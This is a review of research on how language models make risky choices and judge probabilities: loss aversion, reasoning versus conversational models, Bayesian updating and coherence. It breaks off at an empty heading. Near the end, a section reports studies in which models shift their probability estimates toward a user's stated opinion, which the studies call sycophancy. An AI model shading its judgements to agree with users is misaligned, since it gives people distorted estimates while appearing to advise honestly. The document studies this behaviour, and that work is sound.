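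Many other benchmarks cannot test the split between biases in preferences and biases in probability judgement, because they average the two together. For example, the "judgment" category of Huang and colleagues combines base rate neglect and anchoring with sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. If a model became better at probability and more human-like in its preferences, the two changes could cancel out in the average.

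## Choices between gambles: measuring risk attitudes in newer models

An agent refuses the bet on winning $110 or losing $100 if its loss aversion (λ) is above about 1.1. Agents with λ = 1.2 and λ = 2.25 both refuse it, and Bini and colleagues count both refusals as human-like. To tell these agents apart, a researcher has to vary the amounts and find where the answer changes. Three studies from 2026 did this with newer models, including reasoning models. When the odds were stated, the reasoning models chose almost entirely by average payoff.

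### From choices to parameters

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) uses a simple rule to estimate λ from a model's choices. The model accepts or rejects each of a series of coin tosses. Every toss wins $6 on tails, while the loss on heads rises from $2 to $7 across the series. For example, a model might accept every loss up to $4 and reject losses of $5 or more.

1. If value is proportional to money and both sides of the coin get equal weight, the model is indifferent when ½ × 6 = λ × ½ × L, where L is the loss. So λ = 6/L at the point of indifference.
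2. Rejecting a loss of $5 means that λ is at least 6/5 = 1.2.
3. Accepting a loss of $4 means that λ is at most 6/4 = 1.5.
4. The estimate is the average of the two, 1.35.

Someone with the classic human λ of 2.25 would accept a possible loss of $2 and reject $3. An expected-value maximiser accepts $5, is indifferent at $6 and rejects $7. If it declines at $6, the rule gives it a λ of (6/6 + 6/5)/2 = 1.10, although it has no loss aversion. Estimates just above 1 can therefore result from how an agent breaks ties.

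Measuring curvature requires choices without losses. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10. If the value of x dollars is x^α and the agent weighs the probability correctly, then 4^α = ½ × 10^α, which gives α = 0.76. But an agent with no curvature (α = 1) that gives an even chance a weight of 0.4 would also be indifferent. Changing the prize doesn't separate the two explanations, because under both, the equivalent sure amount rises in proportion to the prize. To separate them, researchers need either gambles at several probabilities and an assumed formula for the weights, or gambles with two non-zero prizes.

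Real choices are also noisy, so researchers usually add a parameter for decisiveness, β:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × D))

D is the value of the gamble minus the value of the alternative. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at a very high β it always takes the option it values more. A computer then searches for the parameters that best reproduce all the choices.

### Reasoning models follow the average payoff

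In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik gave the same gambles to 20 models and to 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models are commercial and seven are open, meaning that anyone can download them. The other six are snapshots from the training of one open family, Olmo 3. The gambles resemble classic ones but have new numbers, which makes it harder for a model to recall an answer. There are only three basic pairs:

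| Option A | Option B | Average payoffs | Expected-value maximiser | Tversky and Kahneman's median student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | A | A |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

The last column follows from the 1992 estimates of curvature and probability weighting. Each pair also appears with losses in place of gains, which reverses every choice in the last two columns. Ge and colleagues showed the options in both orders, varied whether the model had to explain its choice, and gave each model every version ten times.

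They then calculated the share of times each model picked a given option in each version, and correlated these shares between models. A correlation of 1 means that two models' shares rise and fall together across the versions, and 0 means that the shares are unrelated.

The commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser. For the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were all below 0.5. Correlations between models were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or less across groups. A model's type was therefore a better predictor of its choices than which company made it.

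Neither group chose much like people. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42, and the reasoning models were less similar to them. The participants' own choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of the expected-value maximiser. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the gambles they chose, which bring out people's departures from expected-value maximisation. In the table, the median student disagrees with the expected-value maximiser on two of the three pairs.

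A low correlation with an expected-value maximiser's choices doesn't show that a model is irrational. Someone with no other money whose utility is the square root of her wealth would choose B in all three pairs. Her choices are consistent with expected utility theory, but they match the expected-value maximiser's in only one pair.

Sensitivity to order is harder to defend, since no utility function depends on which gamble comes first. The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models, and the human participants were much closer to the reasoning models. So conversational models differ from an expected-value maximiser partly because they respond to layout, which is not a human-like attitude to risk.

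The conversational models were also more sensitive to whether a gamble involved gains or losses, but a low score for this sensitivity can reflect steady risk aversion as well as a framing error. An agent gets full marks if its choice reverses when gains become losses. The expected-value maximiser does this, and so does Tversky and Kahneman's median student. A cautious person who prefers a sure gain of 3,500 and also a sure loss of 3,500 gets no marks on that pair, although her choices are consistent with expected utility. The two gifts in the 1979 problem led to identical final outcomes, whereas the gains and losses here lead to different ones.

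Ge and colleagues also estimated parameters from the choices. When the odds were stated, GPT-5.1 had a curvature of 0.87 and a weighting parameter of 0.81, almost the same as people's 0.87 and 0.79. Decisiveness differed greatly, at 1,000 for gains and 802 for losses in GPT-5.1, compared with 96 and 0.01 in people.

Three pairs of gambles are too few to estimate these parameters reliably, so the raw choices are better evidence than the fitted values. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1's curvature runs from 1.28 to 1.35 and excludes the best estimate, while the interval for people runs from 0.32 to 3.59.

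The study also cannot measure loss aversion (λ). Each gamble contains only gains or only losses, and among losses λ multiplies the value of both options. Choices between losses therefore depend on β and λ only through their product, so a decisive agent (high β) and a loss-averse one (high λ) look the same. When Ge and colleagues fitted λ, it hit the upper limit of 1,000 for several reasoning models.

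### Described odds and outcome histories

Investors rarely see stated odds and more often see a record of past results. Psychologists have found that people choose differently when they learn about a gamble from its outcomes instead of from a description. Ge and colleagues tested for a similar difference in models by replacing the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, drawn at random from the same gamble.

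With histories, every commercial model became less like an expected-value maximiser and more like the human participants. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and largest for the conversational models. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's decisiveness fell from 221 to about 5 for gains and from 244 to 23 for losses. Several open reasoning models also changed sharply, so reasoning does not always prevent the effect. People, by contrast, became more like an expected-value maximiser, which accounts for some of the extra similarity between people and reasoning models.

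A model that sees a history of payoffs instead of stated odds must first estimate how likely each payoff is. It may then fail to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff because it misjudged the odds, and not only out of preference or carelessness. The history can also be misleading by chance. In the first pair, the true averages differ by only 0.36, but the averages of two 20-payoff histories typically differ by about 15. Longer histories reduce this noise, and the commercial conversational models chose more like an expected-value maximiser with 100 payoffs than with 20.

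The models read these histories rather than choosing repeatedly and learning from the results, as participants do in many experiments on people. The gap is therefore only an analogue of the human one.

### Asking for an explanation

Ge and colleagues asked models to give only their choice, to add a one-sentence explanation, or to add a brief mathematical explanation. Asking for one sentence brought most models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for mathematics often gave worse results than asking for one sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with no explanation, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were stable under all three instructions.

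One likely reason for the weak effect of mathematics is that the models were asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. A conversational model that follows this order gives the letter before it has calculated anything. Ge and colleagues did not test putting the explanation first. If a user asks a conversational model to pick a fund and then justify the pick, any calculation in the answer may have had no part in the choice.

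### Mathematical training, or thinking before answering?

The open models allow a closer comparison because several come in two versions. Qwen2.5-7B has a conversational version and one trained for mathematics. Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each have a conversational version and a "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In all three pairs, the version trained for mathematical reasoning chose much more like an expected-value maximiser. Ge and colleagues conclude that this training is the key difference between the two groups of models.

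The snapshots of Olmo 3 show roughly when the difference appears. Its developers trained it in three stages after the initial training on text:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers.
- In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
- In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check.

When the odds were stated, the thinking version already chose almost exactly like an expected-value maximiser after the first stage, and the later stages changed little. When it was given histories instead, the preference stage seems to have mattered more. The 7B thinking model's decisiveness for gains rose from about 22 to 1,000 after that stage, although Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect across the models.

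The conversational Olmo model started from the thinking model's first-stage snapshot. After its own fine-tuning on example answers, its decisiveness for gains with stated odds was 309, compared with 1,000 for the snapshot. The earlier mathematical training was evidently not enough to keep decisiveness high. Either the conversational training weakened what the model had learned, or the model no longer used it because it had stopped working through the problem before answering.

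An experiment in *Sparks of Rationality* points to the second explanation. Ala Tak and colleagues used Qwen3 models whose thinking mode can be switched on and off, so the learned parameters stay the same. The models chose between a sure amount, from $10 to $100, and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of a larger prize. The gamble's average payoff was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. With thinking off, models often gambled at about the same rate whether the average payoff was above or below the sure amount. With thinking on, they switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where the two were equal. The main model, Qwen3-4B, then had curvature and probability weighting close to those of an expected-value maximiser.

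Tak and colleagues also tested the axioms behind expected utility, such as the rule that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. Models with thinking enabled followed these axioms more consistently. Some of these tests included an instruction to maximise money. The gambles did not, so the models chose by average payoff there without being told to.

The effects of mathematical training and of thinking before answering are hard to separate completely, because the training teaches a model to write out its working. But the on-off comparison suggests that calculating while answering accounts for much of the difference in choices. Someone who turns off a reasoning model's thinking, perhaps to save time or money, can't count on it to choose as it would with thinking on.

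### Loss aversion in choices and in ratings

The best estimates of λ come from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, in which Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg tested nine models in June 2026. They simulated 30 participants per model, and each participant made 90 choices between a sure amount and a gamble at even odds, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. A third of the choices set a possible gain against a possible loss, and these choices identify λ.

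λ alone can mislead when value curves differently for gains and losses. The last column of the table therefore uses all the fitted parameters to work out what gain would make a model indifferent to an even chance of losing £5.

| Model | λ | Gain that offsets a £5 loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1.03 | £5.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.46 |
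| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | £2.48 |

Seven of the nine models would require between £5.13 and £5.63. Tversky and Kahneman's students required a little over twice the loss, which would be about £10. The last two rows are less reliable, because no formula fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well, and GPT-4o-mini took the gamble in 54% of the cases where the gamble's average payoff was lower than the sure amount.

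Five of the nine models followed the average payoff closely: Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the two GPT-5 models. They chose the gamble in at least 94% of the trials where it was better and in at most 10% of those where it was worse. When the two options were equal, most models preferred the sure payoff.

That preference also appears in a second experiment, where GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 decided whether to buy a stock before a news event. In most conditions, they chose the better option at least 99% of the time and always declined a gamble whose gain equalled its loss. The fitted λ was often 1.106, close to the 1.10 that the coin-toss rule gives for an expected-value maximiser that declines ties. Marks and Vollberg rightly refuse to interpret these values as loss aversion.

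They also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each outcome came in a separate prompt, models generally rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but equal losses only about halfway from zero to the bottom. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. The asymmetry disappeared for GPT-5-nano and reversed slightly for Kimi K2.5.

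The asymmetry was also largely absent from the choices, so a model's isolated statement about how painful a loss would be is a poor guide to what it will choose. Marks and Vollberg point out that this doesn't prove that the ratings and the choices draw on different values, because a choice always puts outcomes side by side, as the joint ratings do.

How much the models differ from people depends on which human estimate is right. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite three analyses that combine earlier studies. The first gave an average λ of 1.96 from 150 studies, and the second gave 1.31 from 17. The third, which Yechiam co-authored, reanalysed the data behind the first and found a λ of only 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order. If the third is right, a λ just above 1 is normal for people too, and the models differ mainly from the textbook account of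 people.

### Induced fear and risk taking

In experiments on people, fear tends to reduce risk taking and anger tends to increase it. Tak and colleagues tried to induce these emotions in models in two ways. In the first, they prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling a given emotion. In the second, they left the prompt unchanged and added a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations. They derived this pattern by comparing the activations for emotional and neutral text.

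Under the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however favourable the odds. It also rejected every bet in a set of coin tosses with gains and losses from $5 to $14, including an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5, which gains $4.50 on average. Because it rejected every bet, its loss-aversion coefficient, λ, has no finite estimate. The anger prompt made the model gamble more, even when the sure amount was better. Softening the wording of the prompts did not reliably moderate their effect.

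Changing the activations produced smaller and more gradual shifts. When fear was induced this way, Qwen3-4B still gambled more as the gamble improved. In the coin tosses, it behaved as if it required an extra fixed gain before accepting any loss. These shifts were more like those seen in people, but less reliable across tasks.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. With the fear prompt, a model typically worked out the better option, noted that the user wanted it to act afraid, and took the safe choice to follow that instruction. This also explains why thinking did not prevent the effect, because a model that reasons carefully can play the role more thoroughly. The effect differed between model families. Tak and colleagues tested only open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and did not test whether an investor who merely sounds frightened would get more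 cautious advice.

### Ambiguity, delay and ownership

Studies of gambles usually use stated odds and immediate payouts, so they reveal little about attitudes to ambiguity or delay. Tak and colleagues tested both. Most of their models showed near-maximum ambiguity aversion. A habit of picking the first urn can't explain this result, because the order of the options was random, though it might explain the aversion found in the sixteen-question test. One apparent exception, the conversational Olmo-3-7B, came out as neutral only because it kept choosing by the order of the options.

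Both urns offered the same prize, so the models may have been indifferent between them and chosen one only to break the tie. The experiment on people in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) instead uses a portfolio in which participants can reduce their exposure to unknown odds by making their payoffs in the uncertain states more equal. Attitudes to ambiguity vary widely between people, unlike those of most of these models.

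The evidence on time preference is weaker. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the standard method, in which researchers offer a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and assume that the agent multiplies each reward by a discount that depends on the delay. To characterise a model, they must then fit the discount function, check that it is stable in different contexts and compare it with people's. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) notes that human bias towards the present is well documented, but that researchers have not fully described how AI assistants behave.

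Most of the models Tak and colleagues tested did not meet the conditions for this kind of fitting. An impatient agent should want a bigger premium for a longer wait. Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, accepted a smaller premium for a longer wait, which no ordinary discount function allows. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, but its discounting changed when thinking was off.

Asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, Qwen3-8B calculated in one response that $100 would grow to only $100.05 at a realistic daily interest rate, so waiting was better. Its reasoning then went back and forth over the fact that the question had not stated an interest rate, and it answered that it was indifferent. Anyone who recorded only that answer would wrongly conclude that the model discounts money by about 5% a day.

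The models also set inconsistent prices for objects, so choosing well between gambles evidently does not guarantee sensible pricing. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, which economists often attribute to loss aversion. All the models showed the reverse. Qwen3-4B would pay an average of $7.89 for items such as mugs and notebooks but would sell them for $5.17. An agent that traded at these prices would lose $2.72 on average each time it bought an item and sold it again. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote a "fair" price when they sell.

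### Do better models become more human-like?

Bini and colleagues concluded that preferences become more human-like as models advance. The newer results show that this trend does not extend to reasoning models, at least for choices with stated odds, though the original finding may still hold for the conversational models it covered. Ge and colleagues found that larger open models generally chose more like people, and more like an expected-value maximiser, than smaller ones did. Reasoning training moved models strongly towards maximising expected value and usually made their choices slightly less like people's.

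The disagreement comes partly from the questions. In three of the six preference questions, the options have the same expected value, so a model that maximises expected value can still give the human-like answer. Varying the payoffs shows how much expected value a model would give up to keep its preference, and most of the recent models would give up very little.

The loss aversion question has a similar weakness. The fitted parameters for Claude Sonnet 4.5 imply that it would accept a gamble with a £5 loss only if the gain were at least about 9% larger than the loss, and the gain in the question is 10% larger. A model this close to the threshold could easily reject the gamble some of the time, as Claude 3 Opus did in 66% of its answers, even if it were much less loss-averse than Tversky and Kahneman's students.

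Results for the older models in the newer experiments also suggest that the method affects the findings. Llama 3.1 70B, a conversational model from 2024, showed almost no loss aversion (λ = 1.03), so the lack of it is not limited to reasoning models. Reasoning seems to make choices more consistent, in that they follow the payoffs and ignore the order of the options. None of these studies gave the same models both the classic questions and a full range of gambles, with thinking switched on and off, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the questions.

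## Tests of probability judgement: consistency, updating and confidence

Most of the gambles above stated the odds in the prompt. An adviser usually has to estimate them, and a model that always picks the option it calculates to have the higher average payoff can still choose badly if its probabilities are wrong. Researchers have tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other (coherence), whether they change by the right amount given new evidence (updating), and whether the model is right as often as its stated confidence implies (calibration).

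A forecaster can pass some of these tests and fail others. If she forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days, she is coherent and perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't update on evidence such as clouds.

### Early tests of coherence

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. Each question came in a separate prompt, and the models had to reply with a number and nothing else. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example:

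P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were close to zero, those with one extra plus term were too high, and those with two extra were higher still.

This happens if every estimate is pulled towards 50%. Suppose someone's underlying probabilities for the three terms above are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which are coherent, but each answer is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1. The answers are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the sum is 0.10 instead of zero. The added 0.1 raises the sum for each plus term and lowers it for each minus term, so the error depends only on how many more plus terms there are than minus terms.

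Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models and people may both combine limited evidence with a prior centred on 50%. The pattern alone can't establish this, because answering 50% to every question without thinking would produce a similar pattern. The larger models were more coherent, though none was fully coherent.

GPT-5 did much better in a direct comparison with people. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, an earlier study had asked each of its American participants for 78 probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states or combinations of states. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, put the same questions to GPT-5 and told it to answer as 553 of the participants, described by age, gender, education and region. People sometimes rated a combination as more likely than *both* of its parts. GPT-5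 made only the milder mistake of rating it as more likely than one part. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's did not reliably do so. However, GPT-5 was released almost five years after the election, so it may have known the results.

### Direct answers against the law of total probability

Those questions named every event the model had to consider. Financial judgements often depend on something hidden, such as whether a source is reliable. In October 2026, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on problems of this kind using the *law of total probability*:

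P(X) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) + P(not Z) × P(X | not Z)

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. It gives a bond fund a 90% chance of gaining if the bank cuts and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The parts imply 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the model answers 0.75 when asked directly about the fund, it contradicts itself. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p):

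1. The direct answer gives ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10.
2. The parts give ln(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66.
3. The gap, or *residual*, is 0.44.

On this scale, raising a probability from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 2.5 percentage points gives a residual of about 0.1.

One test item asks whether an invented textile plant will close. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Careful sources are right in 85% of their reports and careless ones in 55%, and 65% of sources are careful. The model is given the sources' track records and three conflicting reports. In separate calls, it then estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure first if that newspaper is careful and then if it is careless. The correct answers are 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374, which satisfy the law of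 total probability. Other items involve fault diagnosis, tables of counts and claims with several linked parts. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Average direction | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | +0.01 | 500 |
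| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero. For the two most coherent models, the direct answer differed from the value implied by the parts by less than two percentage points on average. Both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

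The middle columns come from a subset of questions that Potash asked in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". If a model's residuals are +0.3, 0 and −0.3 across the wordings, its answers are unstable, but averaging them removes the error. If the residual is +0.3 every time, the model's judgements conflict and asking again won't help. The persistent part and the noise are both root mean squares, which give extra weight to large errors. DeepSeek's persistent part exceeds its mean residual because the model was almost exact on most items and far off on a few.

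GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but more of Gemini's error persists across wordings. The difference is uncertain because the intervals for the persistent part overlap (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini).

Residuals fell almost to zero when a simple problem stated every number, and no model's mean exceeded 0.055 on source and fault-diagnosis items of this kind. Stating the numbers helped less with claims that had several linked parts, where Haiku's mean residual was still 0.38 and Grok's 0.23, although GPT-6.1 Sol's was only 0.01. When these items used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, the residual rose to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Words alone were not the main obstacle, since six of the seven models stayed between 0.04 and 0.11 on fault-diagnosis items described in words.

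More reasoning was not associated with more coherent answers. The two most coherent models reasoned least, and when a question's wording led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent. All the models did some reasoning, so the results don't show how coherent their answers would be with reasoning switched off.

A large residual is a useful warning that the direct answer may be inaccurate. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth as when the residual was below 0.1. Part of this is automatic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. But the residual doesn't indicate which answer is more accurate. The answer calculated from the parts was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, so using it in place of the direct answer would not generally improve accuracy.

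### Updating when the evidence is clear

Coherence tests compare answers based on the same information. To test updating, researchers add evidence and compare the new probability with the one given by Bayes' rule. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments in which the participant knows the mix of balls in each of two bingo cages and the chance that each cage will be picked. Someone secretly picks a cage, draws balls from it and shows them to the participant, who guesses which cage they came from.

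Suppose cage A has a one-in-three chance of being picked. Two-thirds of its balls are red, compared with half of the balls in cage B, and six draws produce four reds. The sample looks exactly like cage A. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, O = Q × R, the prior odds Q on A are 1/2. The likelihood ratio is

R = (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² / (1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.40

The odds on A are therefore 0.70, a probability of 41%, and the better guess is B.

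A formula associated with the economist David Grether describes the ways in which people miss this answer. As Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, explain, it adds an exponent to each ingredient:

O = Q^α × R^β

Both exponents equal 1 under Bayes' rule. An α below 1 means base rate neglect. In the example, α = 0.2 raises the probability of cage A to 55%, so the participant picks the wrong cage. A β below 1 means underreaction to the evidence, and a β above 1 means overreaction. The probability of cage A is 37% with β = 0.5 and 58% with β = 3.

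Mu and colleagues scored people and models by their expected share of correct guesses, as a percentage of a perfect Bayesian's. People scored above 96%, though some relied too much on the sample and others too much on the prior. GPT-3.5 scored 12% lower than people in one experiment and 22% lower in another. GPT-4 scored about the same as people, GPT-4o scored 1% and 3.5% higher, and the early reasoning model o1 came close to 100%.

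The written answers show that the two models made errors for different reasons. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, as people do in the engineers and lawyers problem. GPT-4 generally used Bayes' rule but made algebraic mistakes. A researcher who recorded only the chosen cage might not be able to tell the two errors apart.

### Harder evidence, and choosing what to look at

The cage problem supplies every number. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a list of past cases, each with an outcome and up to five yes-or-no features, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. With no features or only one, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both at high reasoning effort) and GPT-5.5 (at medium effort) made no errors that worsened decisions. With three features, errors in belief began to worsen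 decisions, and the effect was larger with five.

Some of these errors may be reasonable guesses, because the prompt doesn't mention that only the number of features present matters in the true process. With five features there are 300 past cases, 50 for each possible number. A new case with two features present therefore has 50 relevant past cases, but only about five of them have the same two features. When Sun, Wang and colleagues took the frequencies for exact matches as the correct answers, the measured errors fell, so the models may have been relying on exact matches.

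*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compares people with models on a task that also requires them to gather the evidence. One of four buttons is biased and lights up red 90% of the time, while the others do so 50% of the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased one.

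Green is much stronger evidence than red here. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. A red light multiplies the odds on that button by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which raises the chance to 37.5%. A green light multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which lowers the chance to about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the most likely available button and name the most likely one at the end, which succeeds in 67.8% of games.

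People succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. With extended reasoning, several models matched or beat people at drawing the right conclusion from the evidence they had collected, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. The weakness in choosing buttons would not show up in a test where the model is given the evidence.

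Probability judgements are harder to score when the evidence is in ordinary language. Cheng and colleagues showed models testimony from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and compared their probabilities of guilt with an approximate Bayesian answer. Larger models such as GPT-5 followed that answer moderately well without being told how to update, and smaller ones did so more noisily. The Bayesian answer depends on another model's ratings of how strong each piece of testimony was, though people largely agreed with those ratings. The order of the evidence also affected the models' probabilities somewhat. *Everything Is Prediction* describes a related failure, in which rearranging the examples in a prompt changes a model's predictions.

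### Judgements about social groups

Language models can exaggerate how well group membership predicts a person's opinions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had two Claude and two Llama models answer survey questions as people with given characteristics. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks in real American surveys, but it explained up to about 67% in the models' answers. The same exaggeration appeared for almost every combination of question and group, and the more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

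This resembles overreaction to evidence, although the models were playing a role and were not asked for a probability. People exaggerate group differences too. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models interpret arbitrary stimuli, and reported that people's stereotypes magnify real differences, whereas models' stereotypes can bear no relation to the human data. This suggests that a person's stereotype would get the direction of a difference right more often than a model's.

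In a problem with simpler evidence, models did about as well as people. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of them had performed surgery. They also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. Both models' second estimates, like people's, were close to the result of applying Bayes' rule to their other estimates.

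The models were more sensitive than people to the order of the questions. In almost every trial, they estimated the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, which implies that the person who operated must be the doctor. When Claude gave this estimate first, it then put the probability that the doctor operated at 100% in all 210 trials. When it gave the estimate last, its median answer was 95%, which contradicts its later estimate of zero. The order effect was smaller for GPT-4o and smallest for people.

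Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to assess a person who had reached the same statistical conclusion. The models condemned that person more strongly than people do. A model that criticises someone for using base rates may therefore still give the same answer itself.

### When the user has an opinion

Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call excessive agreement *sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a belief error if the model moves its probability towards the user's opinion by more than the opinion justifies as evidence. This is difficult to measure because the opinion can be informative. For example, a user who expects a negotiation to fail may have noticed something the model doesn't know.

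In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by comparing answers to the same question in three forms: with no opinion, with a named third person's opinion ("Emma believes…"), and with the user's opinion ("I believe…"). If a model treats an opinion only as information, the opinion should have about the same effect whoever holds it. The questions covered how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country.

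| Model | Total shift towards the user's opinion (log-odds) | Effect on a 50% estimate | Shift towards a third person's opinion (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | rises to 76% | −0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | rises to 65% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | rises to 63% | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | rises to 60% | 0.32 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | rises to 57% | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | rises to 54% | 0.08 |

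All six models' answers shifted significantly towards the user's opinion. The two small Llama models' answers didn't shift towards the third person's opinion, or shifted slightly away from it, so their shift towards the user is almost entirely deference to the user. GPT-4o-mini's answers shifted nearly as far towards the third person's opinion, so most of its shift is a response to opinions in general. The control isn't perfect, because it might be sensible to give more weight to the user, who may know more about the situation than Emma, a third person named without explanation.

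Atwell and colleagues also tested whether agreeing with the user made models worse at updating. They asked each model for its prior and the likelihood of the evidence, then calculated the posterior these implied. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the model's own posterior typically differed from this benchmark by 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B.

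A user's opinion could move the model's answer closer to the benchmark or further from it, depending on which side of the benchmark the answer was already on. Suppose a model's own numbers imply 57%. If it has overreacted and answers 65%, an opinion that pushes it to 70% increases the error. If it has underreacted and answers 50%, a push to 55% reduces the error, although the model has not reasoned any better. Both effects appeared in the data and partly cancelled out in the averages, so a sycophantic model can seem no less accurate overall even though its errors come to depend on what the user thinks.

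The models in the table are small or older. The study included no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have given way more or less than the models did.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

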